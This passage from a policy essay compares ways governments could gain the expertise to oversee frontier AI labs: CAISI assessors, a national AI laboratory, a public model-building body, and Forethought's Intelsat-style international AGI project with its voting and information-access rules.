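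CAISI would also have to decide whether to do the assessments itself. Under OpenAI's plan, it would certify private assessors, whom the labs would hire. Khan objects that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work to handle, which is hard to argue when there are only about five labs. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and would not depend on the labs for their fees. They would also get better at judging models with each assessment, while officials would get little practice if they only certified private assessors. But CAISI would have to find enough assessors willing to work for federal pay, and Khan thinks staff, rather than computing, would use up most of even a $100 million budget.

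The draft Great American AI Act takes the licensing route by requiring large developers to hire a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, such as Energy, Defense or State, because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and experience with secret technology, and it shares Naval Reactors with the Navy. But it also has the weapons laboratories, so moving CAISI there would not by itself guarantee good oversight.

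### A national AI laboratory

FAS proposes adding an FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department. Because its staff would not be civil servants, it could hire faster and pay more than CAISI. Its researchers could also publish their work, which many company scientists cannot do freely. The Aerospace Corporation's record with rockets is a good reason to take the idea seriously.

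A small version would employ dozens of researchers for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, FAS points to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per employee for all expenses, including equipment and offices, which is less than the federal pay cap. FAS says new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the cap. An FFRDC is allowed to pay such salaries, but at the lab rates used above, $130 million would pay about 200 people and leave nothing for computing.

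Setting up a new FFRDC has recently taken about 18 months, and the labs would release several generations of models in that time. Under the proposal, the government would also still need its own experts. Federal rules require the Commerce Department to show that it knows enough to evaluate the center's work before creating it, and FAS suggests that a stronger CAISI could supervise the center.

FAS relays advice from an expert panel that sponsors should set a laboratory's goals and let it choose the methods. This suits open-ended research but is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because officials would have to defend the decision and would need to understand how the laboratory reached its answer. The laboratory would also have no more right than CAISI to see an unreleased model, unless Congress gave it that right.

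### A public body that builds its own models

Von Braun thought a good buyer had to do some of the research itself. Taken literally, this means a government should train frontier models too. Its engineers would then know firsthand what goes wrong in a training run and would not have to rely on what the labs chose to tell them.

Most governments can't afford this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. FAS suggests that its laboratory might train smaller models instead. Researchers can learn a lot from a small model about how rewards shape behavior, and they can repeat the experiment many times. But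 some problems may appear only in the largest models.

A public body that did build frontier models would also have trouble overseeing them. Its leaders would be judging their own work while under pressure to keep up with the private labs. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose removing this competition by making one multinational institution the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. That would end the race between companies if every country complied. But the countries behind the consortium would still need a way to check what its scientists told them, and they would have no rival laboratory to ask for a second opinion.

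### Labs as contractors

Governments could instead leave the work with the labs and become their customer. In a national version, the labs would work for one government, much as Bettis and Knolls do. That government's experts could be civil servants, and only one set of secrecy rules would apply. Forethought prefers an international project because a single government might abuse its control of such powerful AI, though Forethought expects an international body to be slower and more bureaucratic.

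Forethought's plan is unusually detailed, although its author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The United States and a group of allies would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would own the resulting models and intellectual property. The labs would then depend on one customer for their most advanced work, and could no longer withhold a model's design from that customer as a trade secret.

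But the project would not automatically know what to do with this power. On the first day its officials would understand very little about the models, and nearly all the expertise would be in the labs, as it was at Los Alamos when the Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratory. The Army could veto Boeing's suppliers for Future Combat Systems and still struggled to manage the program. Yet the draft treaty would require officials to make difficult technical decisions almost at once. A member that wanted to train its own model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, 100 times the EU's threshold, would need the project's approval. Inspectors would then have to verify that the training was not making the model able to automate much of AI research.

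Finding the money to hire enough people would be easier than finding several hundred experts who were good enough to question the labs and did not already work for them. The $427 million in the example above is less than 0.05% of the cost of a trillion-dollar training run.

Forethought does not settle who would employ them. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that a private American company called COMSAT managed the system at first and hired other companies to develop the technology. COMSAT's management role did not fully pass to Intelsat until 1979, so for its first 15 years the international organization relied on a company from its most powerful member to supervise the contractors.

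An AI project could start the same way, because most of the leading labs are American and the United States could probably assemble a staff fastest. The other members would then have to trust American advice about American companies. They could instead lend experts from their own institutes, such as UK AISI, to the project. That would also be quick, but the experts would still answer to their governments and would leave after a few years. A permanent staff employed by the project would be closest to Naval Reactors, since the engineers would answer to the same body that signed the contracts. This staff would take longest to build, and the project would have to pay them something like lab salaries.

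Member states might not let this staff see everything. Intelsat's members were entitled to free access to its inventions and technical data, yet American export rules made it hard for the organization to get information about military satellites. AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the pressure to withhold information would be stronger. Forethought suggests that a few founding members might have full access to the technology and later members less. Even the proposed founders are not equally used to sharing secrets, since five of them, including the United States and Britain, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, while Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands do not.

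The voting rules would leave much of this to Washington. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Major decisions, including the choice of lab and the timing of a model's release, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft does not list the experts' access to information among these major decisions, so the United States could apparently on its own bar a German engineer employed by the project from reading the records of a training run she has doubts about. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, a specialist who is worried about a valve can ask to join the review.

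The founders could close this gap by guaranteeing the project's staff full access in the treaty. The United States might resist, since an engineer who had seen everything could take a lab's methods home. Forethought already expects some distrust among the founders. Its plan would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could use the model without the others' consent.
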